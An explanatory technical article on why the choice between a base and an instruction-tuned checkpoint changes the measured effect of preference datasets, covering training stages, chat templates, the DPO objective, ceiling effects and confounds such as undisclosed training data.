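# Starting from base rather than instruction-tuned models to measure the effect of preference data

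## Base models, instruction-tuned models and preference data

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Turning it into a chat assistant takes several more rounds of training. One of these commonly uses preference data, which consists of prompts with two responses each, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Researchers study preference datasets to find out what models learn from them, such as helpfulness, refusal of dangerous requests, a political slant or just a tendency to give long answers. Each study starts from a checkpoint, a saved set of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and the measured effect depends partly on which checkpoint the researchers use.

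Suppose a team wants to measure the effect of a new preference dataset, and the developer of their chosen open model offers two versions. The base model has only learned to continue text. The instruction-tuned model, or instruct model, has been trained further to answer requests, often with the developer's own preference data. The instruct model is much easier to work with because it already gives usable replies, while the base model is poor at answering questions. But the developer has already given the instruct model training similar to what the team plans, with data that the team mostly cannot inspect. The base model has had less of this training. Which model the team should use depends on what they want to claim and on how the developer turned the base model into the instruct model.

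The literature is harder to follow because some papers use "base" for whatever model the study started from, even if it was already instruction-tuned. *AIR* (2025), a study of what makes a preference dataset effective, uses the heading "Base Model" for a checkpoint that had already gone through instruction training. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) calls Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct its "base reference models". The team needs the narrower sense that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use in their widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, where a base model is one that has been pretrained but has not yet had any instruction tuning or preference training.

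### The usual order of training

Few developers document the whole training sequence, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports how much data was used at each stage for the institute's models of 7 and 32 billion parameters (weights). Pretraining uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text from crawled sources, including academic PDFs. Mid-training then uses 100 billion tokens that the developers chose to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering. The last stage, which produces the base model, teaches it to handle long documents using 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size.

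Mid-training makes the distinction between base and instruction-tuned models less clear. The position paper *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) describes it as training on a smaller, better and usually domain-specific set of unlabelled text. Olmo 3's mid-training data also deliberately includes instruction data, so a base model may have been trained on instructions before instruction tuning begins.

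Even so, a base model by default continues whatever text it gets. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes base models as treating an instruction as text to complete. Jurafsky and Martin give an early example in which a GPT model, prompted to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, produced another request of the same kind, about the theory of gravity.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes that by training the model to reproduce one good response to each prompt. The training objective is still next-token prediction, but developers usually leave the prompt tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to write answers rather than users' questions. SFT involves far less training than pretraining. According to the *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the RLHF Book, an online textbook on training with human feedback, about a million prompts are enough for an excellent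 starting point. The chapter also reports that OLMo 2, an earlier model from the same institute, used a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT. SFT still has a large effect on behaviour. In one of the chapter's exercises, a base model with 1 billion parameters begins by rambling, repeating the prompt and producing malformed role markers. After a few hundred training steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and stops.

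After SFT has taught the model what an answer looks like, preference optimization uses the pairs to shift it towards some answers over others. The RLHF Book describes this change as mostly one of style, with a smaller gain in capability. Many recent models then go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model for correct answers to problems where the answer can be checked, such as mathematics problems.

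Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured how each stage of training changes the stances a model expresses. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on one of two instruction datasets and asked them 550 value-laden questions at intervals. GPT-4o judged whether each response supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. On immigration, SFT on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of a neutral stance by 0.38, and the probability was already near its peak after 9% of the training steps. SFT on Alpaca, a synthetic set of task prompts, raised the probability of neutrality by only 0.01 and that of support by 0.15. Later preference training on UltraFeedback, a popular set of preference pairs, changed the probabilities of the immigration stances by 0.02 to 0.12 when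 the method was DPO (explained below).

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that SFT sets a model's values and that preference optimization rarely resets them, though one of the other methods they tried moved support on climate change by 0.27. They found that one reason for the small shifts is that the chosen and rejected responses in standard datasets express nearly the same stances. When they built synthetic pairs with a clear gap in values, preference training did change what the models expressed. A team that finds no effect may therefore be using pairs that differ too little in the trait it is measuring.

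The order of the stages is a convention, and not every model follows it. Apertus 1.5 8B goes through reinforcement learning before DPO and then through a final alignment stage, according to *Represented but misread* (2026). That study could follow the change step by step because the developers of OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus released a checkpoint after each stage. With these models, the team can also start from the SFT checkpoint, which answers questions but has not yet had a separate preference stage.

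Most popular models are released without checkpoints between the base and instruct versions. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study of how well language models forecast, compared Meta's base and instruct models. It warns that the difference between them combines the effects of human-feedback training, instruction tuning, safety filtering and format optimization, because Meta releases no intermediate checkpoints. Qwen 3 32B has no released base model, so studies of it have to start from the instruction-tuned model.

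### A preference pair and a chat template

Jurafsky and Martin adapt a pair from HH-RLHF, an early public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. The prompt is "I've heard garlic is a great natural antibiotic. Does it help with colds?" The chosen response is "It can be helpful against colds, but may make you stink." The rejected response is that garlic might be "one of the best natural antibiotics out there" and would therefore help with a cold. The pair doesn't include the reason for the choice. The chosen response is more cautious, shorter and contains a joke, and a model could learn any of these traits from it. One tendency becomes dominant only over thousands of pairs, and which one does depends partly on the model's existing tendencies.

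Before a model can train on the pair, the text has to go into a chat template, the fixed text and markers that developers place around each turn of a conversation. Some of the markers are special tokens, which are vocabulary items reserved for structure. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* sets out the Llama 3 format. If a user asks for the capital of France and the model replies "Paris", the sequence in this format opens with a beginning-of-text token. Then comes a token that opens a header, the word "user", a token that closes the header, the question, and an end-of-turn token. The reply has the same structure, with "assistant" in the header. Four different special tokens therefore appear in seven places, and the role names, the question and the answer are ordinary text.

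An instruct model still works by continuing a sequence, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* documentation stresses. To get an answer, software gives the model everything up to and including the assistant's header, and the model continues from there. If the header is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead.

Chat templates can differ even between models built on the same base model. Mistral-7B-Instruct wraps the user's message in opening and closing instruction tags, while Zephyr-7B, which shares its base model, labels each speaker. Hugging Face warns that using the wrong markers makes performance drastically worse. Most of these markers are useless for the Llama 3 base model because, according to PyTorch's documentation, the extra special tokens are untrained in it. The documentation recommends the plainer base format, which in Meta's specification is the beginning-of-text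 token followed by the text.

The template turns the garlic pair into two sequences that differ only after the assistant's header. An instruct model has been trained on many examples of that header and has strong tendencies in what it generates next, while a base model may have hardly any.

### Two ways to train on the same pairs

The older method uses a reward model. To build it, developers take a language model, usually a copy of the SFT model, and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They train it on the pairs to give the chosen response a higher number than the rejected one. In the next stage, which doesn't use the pairs, the model under training writes its own responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps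 the model close to its starting point, because optimizing for the score alone would make it lose much of what it learned in pretraining.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a reward model or have the model generate responses during training. For each pair, it computes the model's probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses, compares them with those from a frozen reference model (usually a copy of the starting checkpoint), and adjusts the weights to make the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. DPO also needs less memory. Jurafsky and Martin count two language models in memory during training, compared with four for PPO.

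The starting checkpoint affects PPO and DPO results differently. In PPO, the reward model scores only responses written by the model being trained. If a base model responds to the garlic question with three more questions about home remedies, the scores will mostly distinguish between kinds of non-answer. DPO avoids this problem because the preference data already contains the responses. But it starts from the probabilities the checkpoint assigns to those responses, and an instruct model may already give the chosen one a higher probability before training.

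### What a paper may claim

Papers on preference data make claims of three kinds, and they do not need the same checkpoint.

The most modest claim about preference data is a ranking, such as that dataset A beats dataset B. Both datasets are used to train copies of the same model, so much of the checkpoint's influence is common to both runs. *AIR* is designed for this kind of claim. It starts every run from Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an open instruction-tuned checkpoint, and gives every dataset the same 30,000 pairs and a single pass of plain DPO. The ranking still depends partly on the checkpoint. If the model already does nearly everything A would teach it, A will look weak beside a B that teaches something new. The checkpoint also affected the data in *AIR*, since it generated half of the responses sampled for each instruction. The study takes the right precaution by repeating its tests on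 other models and datasets.

A second claim is that dataset A will improve a deployed assistant. The instruct model is the more natural starting point for testing this, because it resembles the model people will deploy. A gain over a raw base model would be weak evidence, since much of it might be something the assistant already has. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* trains two instruct models on HH-RLHF and measures both what they gain in alignment and what they lose in general ability. The paper's stated reason for using them is that instruct models of this size balance capability against the compute they require. They also suit the question, since a model must have abilities before it can lose them.

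The choice of checkpoint most distorts claims about how much a dataset improves a model. In a hypothetical example, a base model that has been trained to follow instructions, but not on safety, refuses 40% of harmful requests, and training on dataset A raises this to 85%. The instruct version of the same model starts at 88% and ends at 90%. One paper could therefore correctly report a gain of 45 points and another a gain of 2 for the same dataset. The 2-point gain is badly misleading as a measure of what a model can learn from the data, because the developer's own training had already left little room for improvement.

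Equal starting scores do not fully solve this. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) split one partly pretrained checkpoint into six branches and gave each a different final 500 million tokens of pretraining, such as generic web text, mathematics or text about safety. These tokens amounted to at most 1% of the earlier pretraining. After identical SFT, all six scored within about one point of each other on instruction following, refusal and capability. The same DPO training still took them to very different endpoints, and so did reinforcement learning. A team could therefore match its baselines' scores and still measure an effect whose size holds for one checkpoint but not for a nearly identical one. The experiment cannot show whether the ranking of two datasets would also change between such checkpoints, because every branch received the same post-training.

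## How the starting checkpoint enters the measured effect

In the earlier refusal example, the same dataset produced a gain of 45 points from one checkpoint and 2 points from another, partly because the second had little room to improve. The rest of the gap depends on how preference training combines new data with the model's existing tendencies. The theory behind PPO and DPO gives a formula for that combination.

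### The starting model as a prior

For a given prompt, let p₀(y) be the probability that the reference model gives to a response y, and p(y) the probability under the model in training. A reward r(y) scores each response. Reinforcement learning from a reward model looks for the p that maximizes

E[r(y)] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

The first term is the average reward of the responses the model generates. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(p(y)/p₀(y)) over these responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The constant β sets how heavily divergence from the reference is penalized, so a small β permits large changes.

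This problem has an exact solution:

p₁(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* gives a short proof that p₁ maximizes the objective. Solving the formula for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p₁). Only the second term depends on p, and it is largest when p equals p₁. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the solution as a Bayesian update, in which the starting model is the prior and exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence.

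An instruct model is therefore a prior that already contains someone else's evidence. Let b(y) be the base model's probability for a response and p₀(y) the instruct model's. As long as neither is zero, some number u(y) connects them through p₀(y) = b(y) · exp(u(y)). Training the instruct model on a new dataset then gives

p₁(y) ∝ b(y) · exp(u(y) + r(y)/β)

u(y) is the developer's contribution. If the developer used preference optimization and reached the optimum, u(y) is the developer's reward divided by the developer's β, up to a constant. If the developer used SFT, there was no explicit reward, but u(y) enters the exponent in the same way. A team with both the base and instruction-tuned weights can compute u(y) for any response, but it can't tell which of the developer's data produced that value or how u(y) varies across the responses it hasn't checked.

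### What DPO counts as progress

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO by running the solution backwards. If a reward determines the best model, then a model also determines the reward for which it would be best, namely β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) plus a constant for the prompt. They combined this with the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that a rater prefers y⁺ to y⁻ is σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)). Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The constant cancels in the subtraction, which leaves a loss that needs no reward model:

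loss = −log σ( β · [ log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)) ] )

The chosen response is y⁺ and the rejected one is y⁻. The square brackets contain only changes relative to the reference. In the usual set-up, training starts from a copy of the reference, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss on every pair is −log σ(0) = log 2 (about 0.69). This initial loss is the same whether the checkpoint strongly favours the chosen response or the rejected one.

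DPO weights each pair's update by how far the current run has moved that pair. The weight is exactly 1/2 for every pair at the start (*Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, 2026), so DPO pushes the model further toward preferences the checkpoint already has. If the developer has already trained on the dataset the team is testing, the new reference includes the earlier gain, the loss returns to log 2, and the optimum adds the dataset's reward to the exponent a second time.

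The reverse problem arises when the reference favours the rejected response. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which it does so by 3 units of log-probability, or about 20 to 1. Once training has cut this to 1 unit, or about 2.7 to 1, the DPO weight (with β = 1) has dropped to 0.12, as if the pair were mostly learned, although the model still favours the rejected response. Among three Llama-3-8B checkpoints compared on UltraFeedback, the more heavily trained references made this error less often, but even the preference-trained checkpoint made it on about 45% of pairs.

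Training logs can hide the starting checkpoint's influence. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) reports results for an SFT version of Mistral 7B trained on UltraFeedback with β = 0.1. In 71.8% of held-out pairs, the trained model favored the chosen response over the rejected one more than the reference model did. But it gave the chosen response the higher probability in only 49.5% of pairs, up from 43.5% before training. The lower figures partly reflect length, because chosen responses tend to be longer and longer texts have lower total probability. A team that reports the 71.8% as "accuracy" is reporting how often training shifted the model toward the chosen response, which is little evidence of how often the trained model gives that response the higher probability.

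### One dataset, three apparent effects

The formula is easiest to follow with a prompt that has only two possible responses. Dividing the solution for one response by the solution for the other removes Z, and taking logarithms turns the products into a sum:

new log-odds = old log-odds + [r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]/β

The odds are the probability of the chosen response divided by the probability of the rejected one, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose dataset A adds 1.5 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 4.5, and a weaker dataset B adds 0.75.

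| Chosen response at the start | After A | After B | Gain from A | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 68% | 32 points | 14 points |
| 90% | 98% | 95% | 8 points | 3 points |
| 10% | 33% | 19% | 23 points | 14 points |

Dataset A produces the same shift in every row, yet its gain ranges from 8 to 32 points. The 8-point gain is a ceiling effect, because no dataset could have added more than 10 points there. The scale is also compressed at the bottom, where a response that starts at 0.1% reaches only about 0.45% after the same shift. This matters for base models because they may give very low probabilities to anything that looks like an answer.

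The same scale applies when the developer has already trained the model on dataset A. If that training took the model from 50% to 82%, the team's own training adds another 1.5 on the scale and takes it to 95%. The team measures a gain of 13 or 14 points from data that would have raised a model not yet trained on it by 32 points.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained one SFT checkpoint, Tülu 2 13B, on each of 14 preference datasets. The checkpoint already scored 91.8 on their safety tests, compared with 32.7 for the Llama 2 base model beneath it, so preference data had little room to raise the score. The best datasets, including HH-RLHF, raised it by only 1.3 points, while training on votes collected by the public website Chatbot Arena in 2024 cut it to 58.1. Because of this ceiling, the 1.3-point gain doesn't measure how much HH-RLHF can teach a model about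 safety.

A gain can also be small when the starting score leaves plenty of room for improvement. In the same experiment, factuality started at 55.4, and no dataset moved it by more than a point. Ivison and colleagues take this as a sign that preference training is poor at teaching new facts. Papers should always report the starting score next to the gain, because it helps readers distinguish a ceiling effect from training that had little effect despite room to improve.

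Converting scores to log-odds helps, but the estimate becomes noisy near the ceiling. With 500 independent test prompts, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.09 at a score of 50% and about 0.32 at 98%, because a score of 98% includes only ten failures.

Two checkpoints with the same average refusal rate can show different effects even when the preference data acts on every request in the same way. Suppose two checkpoints each refuse half of all harmful requests. The first has a 50% chance of refusing each request, while the second refuses half of the requests 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Adding 1.5 to the log-odds of refusal on every request raises the first checkpoint's average to 82% but the second's to only 65%. Converting the second checkpoint's averages to log-odds would then give a shift of 0.64 instead of 1.5. Where possible, the team should compute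 the shift for each prompt and then average the shifts.

The same caution applies to the stance measurements of Bhatia and colleagues, since their "drift magnitude" is a plain difference in probability between two checkpoints. A drift of 0.10 is a larger change in log-odds if the stance's probability started at 0.85 than at 0.45.

### What cancels between two datasets

When a team trains one copy of a checkpoint on dataset A and another on dataset B, both results contain the same starting log-odds. Subtracting one result from the other removes that term, along with the developer's u(y), and leaves only the difference between the datasets' shifts. In the table, A leads B by 0.75 in log-odds in every row. Comparisons like the one by Ivison and colleagues can therefore be informative even though their checkpoint had a long history. That checkpoint averaged 56.8 across all their tests, and the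 models trained from it on 14 different datasets averaged between 51.5 and 61.0. The highest average came from a version of UltraFeedback with separate ratings for each aspect of a response.

A's lead in percentage points, however, shrinks from 14 to 3 in the table as the starting value rises from 50% to 90%. With a few hundred test prompts, noise could easily hide a 3-point lead. A team that starts from a strong instruct model may therefore report that two datasets are equivalent when the high starting value left too little room for the difference to show.

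The cancellation also assumes that each dataset's shift is the same from any starting point. That would hold if training always reached the optimum, but it doesn't always do so. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) derives the optimum, where the reference model's odds for the chosen response are multiplied by (α/(1 − α)) raised to the power 1/β, and α is the share of raters who prefer that response. With β = 0.1 and three in four raters preferring the chosen response, the factor is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. The chosen response would then end above 99.9% whether it started at 10% or 90%, so the checkpoint would barely matter for such a pair at the optimum.

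Actual training ends far from this. Chen and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, an older open model, on HH-RLHF. When the validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference had ranked wrongly. They also explained why these errors are so hard to correct. If the reference favours the rejected response by c units of log-probability, the model ranks the pair correctly only once the loss on it falls to −log σ(βc). For c = 20 and β = 0.1, the loss has to fall from 0.69 to 0.13.

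A shift of 1.5 thus mostly reflects where training stopped. It depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and how readily these weights respond to these pairs, as well as on what the raters preferred. Two checkpoints can differ in all of this, as the near-identical branches in Lu and colleagues' experiment did. They can also differ in how what they learn generalizes to new prompts, which the formula does not cover because it treats each prompt separately.

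If the effect of a preference dataset depends on the starting checkpoint, statisticians call this an interaction. An interaction can reverse the ranking of two datasets, for example when one checkpoint has already learned most of what dataset A teaches. Comparing datasets from the same checkpoint can therefore show which works better from that checkpoint, but not how much either one teaches.

The example also assumes only two possible responses, so any probability the rejected one loses goes to the chosen one. A language model can write countless others, and *Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows that DPO can lower the probability of both responses in a pair. The odds still shift toward the chosen response, but the lost probability moves to text that appears nowhere in the dataset. So the team should also measure what the trained model writes, since a shift within the pairs doesn't guarantee a similar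 shift in behaviour.

### Changing or removing the reference model

In DPO, the checkpoint normally supplies both the starting weights and the reference model. Liu and colleagues kept the starting weights and replaced the reference. They scored the results on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own, and corrected the scores for answer length. The Mistral SFT model scored 7.57 before preference training. After DPO on UltraFeedback, the best score was 16.25 with the usual reference, 20.25 with Mistral's official instruct model as the reference, and 15.37 with the much larger Llama 3 70B Instruct.

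The same swap did not help Tülu 2 7B, which scored 8.50 before this training. Its best score afterward was 10.46 with the usual reference but 7.85 with the Mistral instruct model as the reference, slightly below where it started. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference has to resemble the model in training. A paper should therefore name its reference model as well as its starting checkpoint, because either can change the size of the effect while the preference data stays the same.

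It might seem that a team could escape the problem by dropping the reference. *SimPO* (2024) introduced a popular loss that does so:

loss = −log σ( (β/|y⁺|) · log p(y⁺) − (β/|y⁻|) · log p(y⁻) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response, and γ is the margin by which the chosen response has to beat the rejected one. The frozen p₀ no longer appears. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that with γ = 0 this amounts to DPO with a reference whose log-probability depends only on a response's length, which is impossible for a real language model.

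The starting weights still matter, because training begins from them and usually doesn't change them much. The model's command of English, for example, comes from those weights rather than from the preference pairs. Yuan and colleagues trained for a single pass over the data, with learning rates of at most 1 × 10⁻⁶.

Removing the reference also changes how much weight each pair gets at the start of training. In the example with two responses, take a simplified loss with no reference, no length correction, no margin and β = 1. Its weight on a pair equals the probability of the rejected response, so it is 0.1 when the chosen response starts at 90% and 0.9 when it starts at 10%. DPO starts with a weight of 0.5 in both cases. An instruct model that already agrees with the data would therefore show a small gain under a SimPO-style loss, both because it has little room to improve and because the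 loss gives those pairs less weight. A comparison of base and instruct starts under DPO may not carry over to SimPO, even with identical data.

### A two-by-two design

To find out how far an effect depends on the starting point, the team can run the experiment from both. The design has four cells: the base start without the dataset, the base start with it, the instruct start without it, and the instruct start with it. The earlier refusal example, in which the base model had first received instruction training that said nothing about safety, fills them like this:

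| | Without the dataset | With the dataset | Gain in points | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base start | 40% | 85% | 45 | 2.1 |
| Instruct start | 88% | 90% | 2 | 0.2 |
| Interaction (instruct minus base) | | | −43 | −1.9 |

The interaction term is the gain from the instruct start minus the gain from the base start. In percentage points, it combines the ceiling effect with any other cause of the difference. If the base start went from 50% to 82% and the instruct start from 90% to 98%, as in the first table, the interaction would be −24 points, even though the dataset shifted both models equally in log-odds and the interaction on that scale is zero. In the refusal example, the interaction remains large in log-odds. A log-odds shift of 2.1 would have taken the instruct model from 88% to about 98%, a gain of 10 points, so the ceiling accounts for about 35 of the 43 points. The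 other 8 are missing because the instruct model reached only 90%.

A negative interaction in log-odds fits several explanations equally well. The instruct model may have already learned much of what the dataset teaches, its weights may respond less to the same learning rate, or its training may have stopped further from the optimum. Measuring all four cells at several training lengths helps distinguish these, because a model that is merely slower will keep closing the gap. A positive interaction is also possible if the dataset builds on skills that only the instruct model has. Neither result identifies which part of the developer's training was responsible, since the instruct checkpoint includes all of it.

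Training settings can themselves create an interaction between the starting checkpoint and the preference data. Liu and colleagues' results for two SFT models illustrate this, although the two are not base and instruct versions of the same model. With β = 0.02, UltraFeedback raised the Mistral model's score by 8.5 points and the Tülu model's by 2.0. With β = 0.01, the Mistral model gained 8.7 points, while the Tülu model fell 0.6 points below its starting score. A team that fixed β at 0.01 would therefore conclude that the data harms the Tülu model, even though tuning β for each model would show that it helps both. Both models started below 10 on a 100-point scale, so a ceiling cannot explain the difference in their gains. It is safest to report the interaction across a range of settings and to choose any single setting using prompts excluded from the final score.

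The simplest control for the cells without the dataset is to leave the model untouched, but then the cells with the dataset differ by a whole round of training as well as by the dataset's content. A stricter control trains on the same pairs with the chosen and rejected labels swapped in a random half of them. This keeps the prompts, the responses and the number of steps the same, but removes the consistent preference.

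The interaction is also noisier than a single gain because it combines four scores instead of two. If the scores have independent errors of equal size, its variance is twice that of a single gain. To measure it as precisely, the team then needs about twice as many test prompts or repeated training runs in every cell, depending on which is the main source of noise.

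## What an instruction-tuned checkpoint brings into the experiment

The instruct row of the two-by-two design includes everything the developer did to the model after pretraining. Papers usually account for this by scoring the same checkpoint without the new training (an untreated control) and subtracting that score from the result. The subtraction removes whatever the developer's training contributes equally to both scores. It does not remove confounds (things other than the dataset that could produce or hide the measured difference) that change how strongly the model responds to new data, or those that appear only once the new training begins.

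### Undisclosed training data

Llama 3.1 8B allows a fair comparison of openness because two organisations turned the same base model into an assistant. The Allen Institute published the training data and code for its version, Tulu 3, along with a checkpoint from each training stage. Anyone can search the data for the examples about immigration or medical advice that Tulu 3 was trained on before preference training.

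Meta describes the data behind its instruct models in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) but hasn't released it. The paper reports that SFT used over 2.7 million synthetic coding examples. About 1 million came from a process in which Llama 3 wrote programming problems, attempted them and revised its solutions when tests failed. About 1.2 million more were dialogues about explaining, documenting and debugging code. The multilingual SFT data was 44.2% material from existing language-processing tasks, 34.6% translated reasoning problems, 18.8% model responses that passed a selection step and 2.4% human annotations. A team studying political slant still can't find out how many of the dialogues touched on politics or which side the responses took.

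The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, states that reinforcement learning on reasoning used 3,995 problems. For the SFT stage before it, the report explains how the team filtered problems and responses but gives no total. The team used an older instruct model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to help choose the problems and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to write candidate responses. Any patterns in QwQ-32B's responses that survived the filtering could have passed into Qwen3.

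Only the flagship Qwen3 models went through all four post-training stages. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters learned from the flagships through SFT and on-policy distillation, in which the small model generates responses and learns to match the large model's probabilities for each token. A team that starts from Qwen3-8B because it is cheaper to train therefore inherits behaviour from a much larger model whose data the team can't see either.

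This training also left Qwen3 with two modes. In thinking mode, its default, the model writes out its reasoning before it replies. To switch thinking off, the chat template inserts an empty reasoning block at the start of the reply. Ordinary preference pairs contain no reasoning, so a team might train with thinking off and then test the model in its default mode. The team would then be measuring how far the effect of the training carries over from one mode to the other, and an untreated control tested in the default mode wouldn't correct for that.

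Undisclosed data can bias the result in either direction. If the developer's data pushed the model the same way as the team's, the new dataset will tend to look weak. If it pushed the opposite way, some of the new training goes into undoing the old. The team can use the untreated control to measure where the model stands on the test prompts, but not to determine which case applies.

### Overlap with the dataset under test

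The undisclosed data may include the dataset the team wants to test, since developers reuse public data. According to its report, Meta included the public question sets exams-qa and Conic10k among its multilingual sources and rewrote such data as dialogues. Even if Meta released all its data, a search for exact matches could miss a rewritten example.

Preference datasets also reuse prompts from earlier collections. *AIR* describes UltraFeedback as having 63,967 prompts from six sources, including UltraChat and ShareGPT. A developer who has never used UltraFeedback may therefore still have trained on many of its prompts.

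The size of current SFT datasets makes accidental overlap more plausible. The *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes testing between 0.5 million and 35 million examples for the first SFT stage of a model with only 3 billion parameters, and choosing to use tens of millions. All of UltraFeedback's prompts would make up less than 0.2% of a set of 35 million, so a developer could add an entire preference dataset like it and hardly notice the difference in size. The Nanbeige data concentrates on reasoning, so these figures are not evidence that it contains UltraFeedback.

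Overlap usually makes a dataset look weaker than it is. In the earlier two-response example, it cut a gain of 32 points to 13 or 14. An equally strong dataset for a trait the developer had not trained on could still produce the full 32-point gain and look more than twice as good, so overlap can also distort rankings. Subtracting the untreated control makes this worse because it also removes the effect of the first exposure.

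A team with both the base and instruct weights can check for overlap between the preference dataset and the developer's training data. For each response y, the team would compute u(y), the change in the response's log-probability from the base model to the instruct model. It would do this for the dataset's chosen responses and for newly written responses of similar style and length to similar prompts. A much larger increase for the dataset's responses would suggest that the developer trained on them or on something close to them. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence against overlap, because a single pass over millions of examples may leave little trace of any one of them.

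### Earlier preference optimization

Even without any overlap, the developer's own preference optimization limits the effect a new dataset can appear to have. One reason is the ceiling effect, and the other is that preference optimization may narrow the model's outputs, because it moves probability away from many acceptable answers towards the favoured kind. Meta post-trained Llama 3 over several rounds and used models from earlier rounds to generate training data for later ones, so any narrowing could have accumulated.

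Narrow outputs matter most when the model learns from its own responses. The Qwen team's reinforcement learning used GRPO, a method that generates a group of responses to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average. If every response in the group gets the same score, the prompt gives no signal about which to favour. Suppose the reward depends only on whether the model refuses, and each group has eight responses. A model that refuses a request half the time will produce a group with identical scores less than 1% of the time, while one that refuses 98% of the time will do so about 85% of the time. The second model would change little even if the reward strongly favoured answering, and a team could mistake this for a weakness in the preference data behind the reward. DPO on a fixed dataset avoids this problem.

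SFT can reduce diversity before any preference stage. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) links excessive SFT to a collapse in entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible outputs, during later reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It links this collapse, in turn, to a reversal in rankings, and the interventions tested didn't rescue the collapsed runs. The checkpoint with the best score before reinforcement learning may therefore not be the best one to start from.

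Not every kind of post-training makes a model's responses less varied. In preliminary experiments, the Qwen team found that distilling a large model into a small one improved both the small model's success rate on a single attempt and its Pass@64, the share of problems it solves at least once in 64 attempts. A team running this experiment should therefore measure diversity at its own starting checkpoint instead of assuming that every instruct model has lost it. Sampling eight or more responses to each test prompt and counting the prompts where all the responses show the same behaviour would be enough to detect the problem in the refusal example.

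Starting from a checkpoint that hasn't been through SFT is an option for some tasks. In *RL Excursions during Pre-training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues trained a language model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning directly to checkpoints saved along the way. This was effective very early in training and often matched SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Their experiments concerned reasoning, where a short correct answer may be enough to earn a reward. Studying preference data about tone or refusal requires a model that can hold a conversation, so the result doesn't show that a team doing so can skip SFT.

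The untreated control doesn't remove the bias from narrower outputs, because it records only the model's average behaviour before training.

### Refusals and style that new training wears away

Further training can also undo some of the behavior the developer trained into the model. Suppose a team trains an instruct model on pairs that reward short answers, and its refusal rate for harmful requests falls from 88% to 70%. Comparing it with the untreated model, the team might conclude that the dataset taught the model to comply. But the preference for short answers may have had little to do with the drop, because any further training on harmless conversations might have weakened the refusals.

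Training on the same pairs with half of the labels swapped at random can separate these explanations. If the refusal rate falls to 73% in that control run, only 3 of the 18 lost points come from the preferences in the data, and the other 15 come from further training on those prompts and responses. A base model whose instruction training never covered safety would have fewer refusals to lose, so the same dataset would look much less harmful if the experiment started from that model.

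The lost behaviour can count for or against the dataset, depending on the test. Weaker refusals lower the score on harmful requests but raise it on harmless requests that the developer's model needlessly refused. A paper that reports only results on harmless requests could present the loss of safety training as a benefit of its data.

Published results can be hard to interpret for this reason. In Ivison and colleagues' study, training on Chatbot Arena votes sharply lowered the Tülu 2 checkpoint's safety score. The voters may have preferred answers to refusals, or training with few safety examples may have eroded the refusals learned during SFT. Comparing the scores before and after training on the votes can't distinguish these explanations, because the drop would be the same in either case.

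*AIR* shows how much training against a checkpoint's own style can hurt performance. Each pair combined a response from the starting checkpoint with one from another model. When the chosen response always came from another model, DPO consistently worked against the checkpoint's own way of answering, and the average over three benchmarks was 15.88, compared with 29.39 when either source could supply the chosen response. The untrained checkpoint averages 16.87, so this training left the model slightly worse than no training, even though the annotator had rated the chosen responses higher.

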